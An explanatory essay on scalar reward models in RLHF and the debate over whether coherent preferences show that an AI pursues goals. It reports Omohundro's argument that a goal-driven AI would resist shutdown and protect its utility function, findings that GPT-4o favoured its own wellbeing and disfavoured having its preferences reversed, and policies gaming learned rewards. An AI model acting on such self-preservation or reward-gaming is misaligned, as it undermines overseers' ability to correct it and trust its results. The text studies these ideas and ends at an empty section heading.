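# Reward models that rank every response but pursue no goal

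## What a scalar reward model is and why it ranks every response

A scalar reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which estimates how good the response is. Developers of large language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, the reward model learns to predict which response they would choose, and a second model, the policy, then learns to write responses that score highly. Chatbot users interact only with the policy, because the reward model is used during training.

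A scalar reward model gives each response a single number, so for any two responses it either ranks one above the other or ties them exactly. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. Decision theorists ask the same of a rational agent's preferences.

The underlying statistical model is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is now named, independently rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, 2023). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined it with neural networks to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between short video clips. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language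 models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers, then trained a reward model, and then used reinforcement learning against that reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), this was the accepted recipe around the time ChatGPT came out.

### From comparisons to scores

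For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a chosen response and a rejected one. The data covered 33,000 prompts. Other developers collect one pair at a time, or use an AI model's judgments instead of people's. Comparing responses is easier than scoring them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still choose confidently between two answers.

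Collecting the comparisons already imposes some order. A contractor who ranks nine responses in one list cannot express a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Christiano and colleagues let their raters say that they could not compare two clips, but left those pairs out of the data, so their network learned only from wins, losses and ties.

The network usually starts as a language model, which reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. Its last layer normally turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer and trained the rest to output one number. In the common design, a small linear head multiplies each entry of the final token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce that number.

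The Bradley–Terry model connects the scores to the raters' choices. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and climbs towards 1 as A's lead over B grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

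To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss, a number that is large when the network's predictions are bad. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is larger when the network gave a smaller probability to the rater's choice. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and 1.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point lower. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. Each step pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected responses down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the network has in the wrong order.

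*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what the formula assumes about people. It assumes that every response has a fixed true value, that annotators perceive this value with a bias of their own and pick whichever response looks better to them, and that the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is σ. The paper also notes that a typical dataset compares each response only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses, whereas rating them from results alone would take at least on the order of N log N. The network can work with fewer comparisons because it uses features of the text, so a comparison involving one response also changes the scores of similar responses. For the same reason, it can score a response that has never been compared with another.

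The predictions are only moderately accurate. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labelers and held out a fifth, the models predicted the four groups' choices with 72% accuracy and the fifth group's choices with 70%.

### Training a policy on the score

The finished reward model stands in for the raters, who could never read the volume of text that reinforcement learning produces. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues treat each response as a complete episode, with one prompt, one response and one reward. The usual objective is to maximize the average of

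r(prompt, response) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The second term is a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting policy's, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Developers include this term mainly to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the score, without reinforcement learning. A developer draws N responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

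Developers rely somewhat less on scalar reward models than they did in 2022. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, many now reward the policy for passing the check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that used only such checks and therefore had no reward model. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates responses using written rubrics, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

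Scalar reward models are still used mainly for open-ended tasks. In *Rufus-Air*, a recent example from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an open 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. In the last stage, they used an openly available scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to make the answers more concise, helpful and harmless. During that stage, the policy's win rate, as judged by another language model, rose from 83% to 89% on a benchmark of hard open-ended prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. They ran this stage last because a policy can game a learned reward more easily than one based on checking answers. They also warn that the reward model's scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

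### Completeness, transitivity and a utility function

In decision theory, preferences are complete if, for any two options, one ranks above the other or the two are exactly tied. They are transitive if A ranks at least as high as C whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. A utility function assigns each option a number so that A's number is at least as large as B's exactly when A ranks at least as high as B.

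Now let "A ranks at least as high as B" mean that r(A) ≥ r(B). Both properties follow in a line each:

- Complete: of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so r(A) ≥ r(B) or r(B) ≥ r(A).
- Transitive: if r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(B) ≥ r(C), then r(A) ≥ r(C).

The reward model r is a utility function by definition, since the preferences are just the order of the numbers it assigns to responses. Economists usually have to work in the other direction, starting from choices and showing that some set of numbers fits them.

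The proof requires only that the same text always gets the same score and that the score is a real number (not, say, the error value a computer returns after a failed calculation). It does not depend on the raters, data, loss or weights. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that some developers train scalar models on single responses labeled good or bad, with a different loss from the Bradley–Terry one. Those models also rank every response. Contradictory labels, including circular human judgments, affect which scores the training settles on, but the scores still form an order. Even an untrained network with random weights ranks all possible responses completely and transitively, because it returns a number for every text, though the ranking is worthless. A three-line script that counts the letters in a response also produces a complete and transitive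 ranking.

The network can rank every response because it scores them one at a time. Many generative reward models instead take a prompt with two responses and generate text that indicates which is better (*RRC*, 2026). Such a model could pick A over B, B over C and C over A, because it compares each pair separately.

An example makes the arithmetic concrete. A user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. Response A gives steps that work and scores 2.0. Response B is correct but vague and scores 1.0, and response C wanders off into the history of candles and scores −0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives:

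| Pair | Difference in score | Probability that a rater prefers the first | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 4.5 to 1 |
| A and C | 2.5 | 0.92 | 12.2 to 1 |

The odds multiply, so 2.7 times 4.5 gives 12.2, within rounding. Hamilton and colleagues call this the transitivity of odds and show, following the statistician I. J. Good, that requiring it leads to the Bradley–Terry model. The condition is stronger than an ordering needs, and it applies to raters' predicted choices. If three independent raters each judged one pair with the probabilities in the table, their answers would form a circle about one time in eleven, while the scores 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 would stay in order.

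The scores are partly arbitrary. Adding 10 to all three leaves every probability unchanged, so both sets of scores fit the training data equally well. Doubling the scores changes the probabilities to 0.88, 0.95 and 0.99 but keeps the responses in the same order. Sun and colleagues observe that any transformation that preserves the order would work for picking the best response. Zhao proves that a developer could also add a different constant for each prompt without changing any probability the model gives to a comparison between responses to the same prompt.

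The model therefore also ranks answers to different prompts against each other, completely and transitively, but this ranking has little basis. The Amazon team ran its reward model over several public sets of human comparisons. Responses that people had rejected in Arena Human Preference scored 12.08 on average, while responses that people had chosen in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23. Read as a single scale, this would put the rejected responses 16 points above the chosen ones. Chang and colleagues caution against that reading because the scores have no common zero point. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes the related criticism that such scores reflect relative preference and give no dependable threshold above which a response counts as good. Neither problem affects the proof, because an ordering can be complete and transitive even if it means very little over much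 of its range.

### What the model does at run time

A scalar reward model processes each text once through the layers of its network. The head then computes a weighted sum of the network's output, and that single number is the score. The model keeps no memory of earlier texts, and its weights do not change during scoring.

A policy selects each next word from an enormous number of possibilities, while a reward model only scores the response it is given, so it has no choice to make. InstructGPT's reward model even lacked the layer needed to produce words. A reward model scores responses A and B in separate calculations, and a separate program then compares the scores by subtracting them or sorting the list. The "preference" for A over B is a relation between the two scores, and it exists whether or not anyone compares them.

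The network also cannot observe any effect of its outputs. The score goes to a training algorithm that may change a policy's weights a great deal, and the reward model receives no information about the change that it could respond to. Developers sometimes collect new comparisons of the updated policy's responses and train a new reward model on them, but they decide whether to do this. High scores reward the policy, and the reward model gains nothing by giving them. Its training lowered a loss that depends on predicting raters correctly, and raising all its scores by the same amount would not change that loss. Lambert describes the reward model as playing the role that the environment plays in ordinary reinforcement learning, which is separate from the agent's role.

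A scalar reward model's preferences are complete and transitive over every text that anyone could type, and its numerical scores give a utility function for them. These preferences fully meet the standard formal tests for orderliness, and no human's preferences are known to be as orderly. The model still pursues no goal, because pursuing something means selecting actions for the outcomes they bring about, and the model selects no actions.

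## The view that coherent preferences are evidence of goals

Some AI safety researchers regard complete and transitive preferences as a sign that a system has goals or is developing them. Their argument starts from the fact that an agent with circular preferences can lose money, time or anything else it values and get nothing in return. Since 2025, they have also had measurements showing that language models' stated preferences are surprisingly orderly.

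### The money pump

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the person accepts each time. The person now has the original mushroom slice and one cent less, and the seller can repeat the trades. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

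Each swap followed the person's preferences, yet refusing all of them would have left the person better off. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy does strictly better. The cent can stand for anything the person values, such as the time spent moving slices. Any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would prevent the loss, so the argument is not a reason to choose one ranking over another.

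A similar argument leads from rankings to quantities. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with, because she gave four apples for each orange but got only two or three when she traded an orange back. To avoid such losses, she has to trade at consistent rates, which a utility function can express by giving each fruit a number. Further arguments about bets lead to expected utility, the rule of weighting the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total.

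An agent can have coherent preferences without having a number in mind. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as a fixed budget allows. The administrator's spending will look as though it followed a set price per life, even if he finds the idea repugnant.

### From costly cycles to goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that systems able to improve themselves will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In a conference talk on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, so it drives in circles and wastes time and energy.

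Omohundro named two pressures that reduce irrational behavior. In markets, other agents profit from finding someone's irrational preferences, and in evolution, competing species do the same. Both pressures act only on weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting. An AI that can examine and rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness, and would have a reason to remove any that was easy enough to fix. Omohundro argued that, in the limit, such an AI would behave like the rational agent of economics.

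In "The Basic AI Drives", Steve Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world, so his argument assumes goals from the start. Coherence makes the goals clearer and the pursuit more effective. He described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off plays no chess. It would also protect its utility function from changes and try to acquire resources. Coherence therefore matters for safety, because if coherent preferences reveal goals, they may also be an early sign of this kind of behavior.

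Yudkowsky argues in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on the reference site Arbital, that strong and general optimization should remove dominated behavior when a better alternative is clearly visible. This can happen without anyone aiming for coherence. Programmers do not want their AI to spend money on circular taxi rides, and even an agent with a muddle of shifting drives may notice that it has paid two cents for nothing. People should therefore be unable to predict, in advance, any particular incoherence in a very advanced agent, though it might still have inconsistencies too subtle for humans to find.

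Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that someone can always design a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility. The second is that sophisticated systems are unlikely to be open to such losses. The argument concludes that these systems will behave as if they maximized expected utility. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem establishes the first premise. Rohin Shah accepts the conclusion but argues that it implies nothing about goals, because any behavior maximizes some utility function.

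### Coherence as a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts answered Shah with the more modest claim that the need for coherence could make some kinds of behavior more likely than others. She grants that coherence rules out no behavior, since even a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximizes a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches highest.

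Grace also argues that a system can have internal conflicts even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits its behavior. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happily resting, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look alike, but the second will probably drive off once its passengers settle the argument. In a more realistic example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the classes that the upgrade was for. If the assistant was trying to get a better membership and save money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

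She sees three ways such waste could lead to change. The agent may revise its own preferences, its makers or a selection process may favor more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She expects the result to be an agent much like the original but less conflicted. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than come to value some intricate sequence of trades. It will then waste less and push more forcefully in one direction. She therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is usually also pressure towards pursuing goals.

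Grace does not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and she notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page she wrote for AI Impacts, lists conditions under which an entity would make its preferences coherent. The entity has to be able to detect the incoherence, face a realistic loss large enough to matter, be motivated by that loss to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. In the discussion under her post, Grace and Shah largely agreed that coherence arguments can explain how a system that weakly has goals comes to have them strongly. Grace added that the pressure probably does not exist for a system with no goals at all.

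Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that nobody had explained what a real system's internal preferences are. Grace's argument depends on them, because only real preferences can conflict. In 2025 a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tried to find such preferences in language models.

### How Utility Engineering measured preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the model itself ("You receive a kayak"), and others concern the world, such as an asteroid strike or a fall in global poverty. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually sampled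 ten answers to each prompt to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about all of them would be inefficient. The researchers started with a random selection of pairs, then kept adding pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

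P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 0.84. If both variances are 2, it falls to 0.69, because the draws overlap more. A Bradley–Terry model has only one score for each option, so it cannot make some outcomes noisier than others.

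Mazeika and colleagues compared three main coherence metrics with each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, which they used as a measure of capability.

**Decisiveness** is a model's average confidence in preferring one outcome to the other across different versions of the same question. If a model chooses the same outcome every time, in both orders, its confidence is 100%. If it always answers "A", it has chosen each outcome half the time and counts as indifferent. More capable models were more decisive. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but the proxy is loose because an exact tie is as complete as a strict preference in decision theory, and a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" does not let a model answer that the outcomes cannot be compared.

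They defend reading "always A" as indifference with an example from GPT-4o. Offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting many models' other choices.

The rate of cycles measures transitivity. The researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and computed the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. This probability was below 1% in the largest models. A model that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of the sets, since two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cyclic.

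The accuracy of the utility fit is the share of held-out comparisons in which the language model usually chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. This accuracy rose steadily with capability. It matters more here than the existence of fitted utilities, because they are numbers and would form a complete, transitive ranking even if the model answered at random. Utilities fitted to random answers would predict choices on new pairs poorly.

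The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini held up when the researchers changed the wording, option labels or punctuation, translated the questions into six other languages, or placed them after long software engineering logs. Other tests of rationality found more inconsistency. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) reviews several of them in *Revealed Rationality*. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) built money pumps that worked against language models, and Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, though models committed fewer violations when they reasoned more. That decrease is roughly what the argument from costly cycles predicts, but the money pumps show that the models Chadwick and colleagues tested had not yet reached the end point Omohundro described.

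### Why Mazeika and colleagues see values in the results

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and become more coherent as the models grow. They argue that a model's stated preferences would not fit a single utility function so well if they were a patchwork of opinions from its training text, as many people had assumed, particularly since the answers were sampled independently. Several further experiments are meant to show that the utilities do more than summarize answers to a questionnaire.

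The researchers trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the model's hidden state as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the model's answers. The researchers take this to mean that the model represents utilities internally. Such a probe closely resembles the linear head of a reward model, and its success does not by itself show that the model uses the information available in its hidden state to choose.

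The researchers also tested choices under uncertainty. A coherent agent should value a gamble with equal chances of $100 and nothing at the average utility of the two outcomes. More capable models came closer to this, including on questions that stated no probabilities. For instance, the utility they assigned to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average for the possible candidates, weighted by how likely each was to win.

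Another experiment tested whether models value some things as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final ones, and gave the probability that each start would lead to each end. One starting situation might have a 70% chance of ending well, for example, and the other 20%. As models got larger, their utilities for the starting situations more closely matched the value of the likely outcomes. The match disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made a promotion less likely.

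In the experiment that came closest to testing whether models pursue goals, Mazeika and colleagues asked them open questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models' answers matched their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. The result shows that the preferences carry over from forced choices to free text, but the model only names a painting and takes no steps to save it. A model that had learned from its training text which paintings people admire most could also give the same answer in both formats. In 2026, researchers tested more directly whether elicited preferences guide what models do in actual tasks.

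No developer is likely to have chosen some of these preferences. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny ranking people by country when asked directly. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed, which is similar to Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

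The utilities of models from different developers also became more similar as the models became more capable. The researchers suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the main cause. They acknowledge that one could call the similarity a training-data bias, but reply that a utility function has much more structure than a simple bias and makes it possible to maximize utility.

### Order that nobody built in

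Mazeika and colleagues mention reward models mainly to set them aside. They accept that a reward model represents a form of utility that guides a language model's text, but write that reward models "should not be conflated with an LLM's own internal values". They compare reward models to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns from example answers, and argue that neither the examples nor the reward defines the language model's personal preferences. They also hold that language models can develop utilities that neither copy the training data nor follow simple rewards. These points distinguish a language model's values from the scores that helped to train it, but do not settle what, if anything, a reward model's own coherence is evidence of.

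Yudkowsky's later defense of the argument suggests that coherence and goals have a common cause. Replying to Shah under Shah's post, he described an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap. It loses three cents every time it completes the circle. In practice, he argued, almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will give worse grades to strategies that run in circles. Natural selection has worked in the same way, which is why most animals behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires. On this account, training that rewards good outcomes favors systems that bring those outcomes about, and going in circles interferes with doing so.

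A scalar reward model is coherent because it gives each response a single number, and it would have no preference cycles even if cycles did it no harm. In training, it was never graded on outcomes it had brought about, and it meets none of the conditions for self-reform on AI Impacts' list. People who hold this view can therefore accept that a reward model is perfectly coherent and has no goals.

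An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Coherence is built into a scalar reward model, which never forms preference cycles whether or not it has goals, so the absence of cycles is not evidence either way. In a chat model, coherence is emergent, because nothing in the design prevents the model from preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A in separate conversations. When such a model forms cycles in fewer than 1% of triads, something in its training must have produced that coherence.

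Coherent preferences are weaker evidence of goals the more often language models without goals would have them too. Yudkowsky's explanation fits best where training grades the results of long sequences of actions. InstructGPT's training treated each response as a complete episode, so a series of bad trades across several conversations could not have lowered its reward. Chat models' preferences could also be coherent mainly because the people who wrote the pretraining data write consistently about kayaks, money and asteroid strikes. A model could learn that consistency without being selected for achieving outcomes. The experiments with lotteries and open questions narrow this possibility but do not rule it out.

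Developers could also train coherence into a model on purpose. Andrews proposes giving a language model a role, asking it to divide a budget between goods at many prices, and checking whether one utility function could explain all its choices. If none could, a score between 0 and 1 measures how severe the contradictions are. A score of 0.95 means that the contradictions disappear once each budget counts as 5% smaller. Training would then penalize the gap between the score and 1. Andrews stresses that this would not determine which utility function the model ends up with, and that the function could be a terrible one. After such training, a high coherence score on similar questions would mainly show that the penalty had worked.

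## The view that coherence says nothing about pursuit

Other researchers deny that coherent preferences show that a system pursues anything. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the case with imaginary machines, including a robot that only twitches and an agent that always takes the option labeled "A". A scalar reward model makes a better example, because developers actually build and use such models. The argument has three steps:

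1. A scalar reward model's preferences over responses are complete and transitive, and its scores are a utility function for them.
2. A scalar reward model pursues nothing, because it selects no actions and so cannot select any for their outcomes.
3. Therefore, a system can have complete, transitive preferences and a utility function without pursuing anything.

A single exception refutes a claim about all coherent systems. A script that counts letters is one, but a defender could reply that only simple systems lack goals in this way. Shah anticipated that reply by imagining an agent that could predict how the world would develop and how to change it, but whose predictions never affected what it did. A reward model comes fairly close to this. The Amazon team's network has eight billion parameters and can judge answers to open-ended questions, but it uses what it has learned only to compute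 a score.

The argument shows only that coherence does not guarantee pursuit. Coherent systems might still have goals more often than incoherent ones do. Shah thinks developers will probably build AI systems with goals, and says his argument only limits the reasons people can give for expecting this. He changed "imply" to "entail" in the title of his post at Grace's suggestion, because "imply" can mean "make likely" in everyday English.

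Someone can also pursue a goal without having coherent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. In each comparison the other two colors seem equally nice. The person therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. This person can still drive to the shop, buy a box and decorate a tree.

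### How much a pass can reveal

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass on a coherence test should change a researcher's estimate that a system pursues goals:

odds of pursuit after a pass = odds before × P(pass | pursues) / P(pass | does not pursue).

Suppose a researcher receives 100 sealed systems, 50 of them agents that pursue goals and 50 scalar reward models, and tests each for preference cycles. If 99% of the agents and all of the reward models pass, the agents' pass rate divided by the reward models' is 0.99. About half of the systems that pass are agents, so the researcher has learned almost nothing about whether a system that passes pursues goals.

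A longer test would not help, because a scalar reward model avoids cycles in every set of three, however many the researcher tries. It would catch a system that flips a coin for every comparison, which has only a 0.3% chance of getting through 20 separate sets without a cycle.

Now suppose the researcher tests 1,000 chat models, of which 100 pursue goals. If 90% of the models with goals pass and 5% of the others do, then 90 models with goals pass and so do 45 without. The chance that a model that passed has goals is 67%, up from 10% before the test. But if 60% of the models without goals pass, then 540 of them pass, and the chance is 14%.

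These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, partly because researchers have no agreed way to tell which chat models pursue goals. The calculation is consistent with Grace's claim that coherence matters by changing probabilities. It also shows why the counterexample is weaker against chat models than against the general claim, since the fact that reward models always pass is little evidence of how often a chat model without goals would pass.

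### A utility function for any behavior

Shah's own argument is more general. He shows that any behavior maximizes some utility function, as long as the function can depend on the whole history of what an agent has observed and done. Let h be the history so far and a the next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it maximizes U. A robot that twitches for ten steps earns 10, and any other behavior earns less.

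A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out to Shah that the formula can fail if an agent's actions can end the sequence early. Suppose a robot's rule makes it walk into a pit at the second step. It earns 2 and then stops. If it had stepped around the pit and followed its rule for the remaining eight steps, it would have earned 9, so following its rule does not maximize U. Giving the robot 0 at every step after its first departure from the rule fixes the problem.

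Preferences over histories can also explain behavior that looks like being money-pumped. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If only the final location counts, the traveler has bought two tickets for nothing, but most people would say that the traveler wanted a trip. Someone who swaps pizza slices in a circle could, in principle, want the swaps. To exclude such cases, a defender of the money pump argument could require utility to depend only on states, meaning snapshots of the world at one time. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would take that form, and he notes that people care about some things that snapshots leave out.

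An observer can write down the utility function U only after working out what the agent does, so U predicts nothing new. One commenter called this a "Texas sharpshooter utility function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Some researchers therefore call a system goal-directed only if treating it as a maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. This idea is related to formal tests of agency.

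A reward model's network computes its utility function, so the function is not an observer's invention. The scores also carry information about cases outside the training data, such as the choices of new labelers. This distinguishes the reward model from the twitching robot, which acts without computing any utility. However, the reward model does not act on the utilities it computes.

Shah wrote that he would usually expect goals from an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function. A reward model represents such a function but does not maximize it. If it were trying to produce high scores, it could give every response an enormous one, but it gives −0.5 to the answer that digresses into the history of candles. An observer could still apply Shah's construction to the network and define a function that is highest when the network outputs exactly the scores it actually outputs.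 That function would be as uninformative as the robot's, and it would differ from the one that ranks responses.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions whether capable agents need complete preferences. He reviewed the theorems that writers on AI risk cite against agents that do not maximize expected utility. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity. Their theorem is not about avoidable losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

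Thornley mainly challenges completeness. He points out that an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone deciding between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, and may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences.

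A scalar reward model cannot have a gap, because if two responses tie, a change that raises one score by even a thousandth of a point breaks the tie. Gaps are harder to rule out in chat models. Mazeika and colleagues read GPT-4o's answers about $3,000 and a car as indifference, but the model could instead have had a gap covering a range of sums around $3,000. Offering it $3,001 would be a better test, if its answers were precise enough to show the difference.

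There is also a money pump against gaps, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. An agent that has the egg and a dollar has no preference between these and the album, so it may trade them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then trade the album for the egg, which leaves it a dollar poorer than when it started.

Thornley replies that the agent's preferences do not force it to make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses to swap the album for the egg alone. He proves that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can reason backward from later trades to earlier ones.

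Critics object that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley answers that an agent without this knowledge may lose because of its ignorance, so the loss need not mean that its preferences are defective. This is a fair defense of the agent's rationality, but training might still remove the gaps in its preferences. Another critic asked for a realistic case in which a powerful and useful system would have incomplete preferences. One suggestion was a system for which ranking every possible trade would take too much computation.

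This makes it less safe to assume that nearly all advanced agents would pass a test of completeness, though it doesn't show that they will have gaps. If all 50 reward models passed such a test but only half of the 50 agents in the sealed collection did, the chance that a passing system was an agent would be one in three, compared with one in two if every agent passed.

### Why an agent would care about outcomes

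Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, separates two claims in the usual argument from coherence to danger. The first is that the agent cares about what happens in the future. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about the future will tend to acquire resources and protect itself. Byrnes says coherence arguments support only the second, so anyone who uses them to predict danger also needs a reason to think the agent cares about the future. An agent whose strongest desire was to avoid planning and act at random could satisfy its preferences perfectly without becoming dangerous in this way.

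Byrnes compares this with a pretend stock market in a school class. The students do not care how much fake money they end up with. They want the price display to show their favorite funny numbers, so they leave easy profits for anyone who wants them. Another commenter replied that these students would soon run out of money and that coherent traders would come to dominate the market. That may well be true of markets, where traders who want money can take it from those who do not. Byrnes answered that the main point in dispute in the debate about AI is whether a system will care almost only about outcomes.

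Byrnes accepts that there are good arguments for expecting AIs that steer towards outcomes. One is Yudkowsky's defense that reinforcement learning discourages going in circles when it grades later outcomes. Developers already train models in a similar way when they reward them for solutions that pass a check. Byrnes regards this as a prediction about what developers will do, and uses "coherence argument" only for the reasoning about how an agent that steers towards outcomes will behave. Others use the term for both, so part of the disagreement is about words.

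Whichever way people use the term, the pressure toward coherence that Grace describes would have nothing to correct in a scalar reward model. She notes in a footnote that preferences expressed as consistent numbers assigned to everything would already be coherent.

### Whether a reward model has preferences at all

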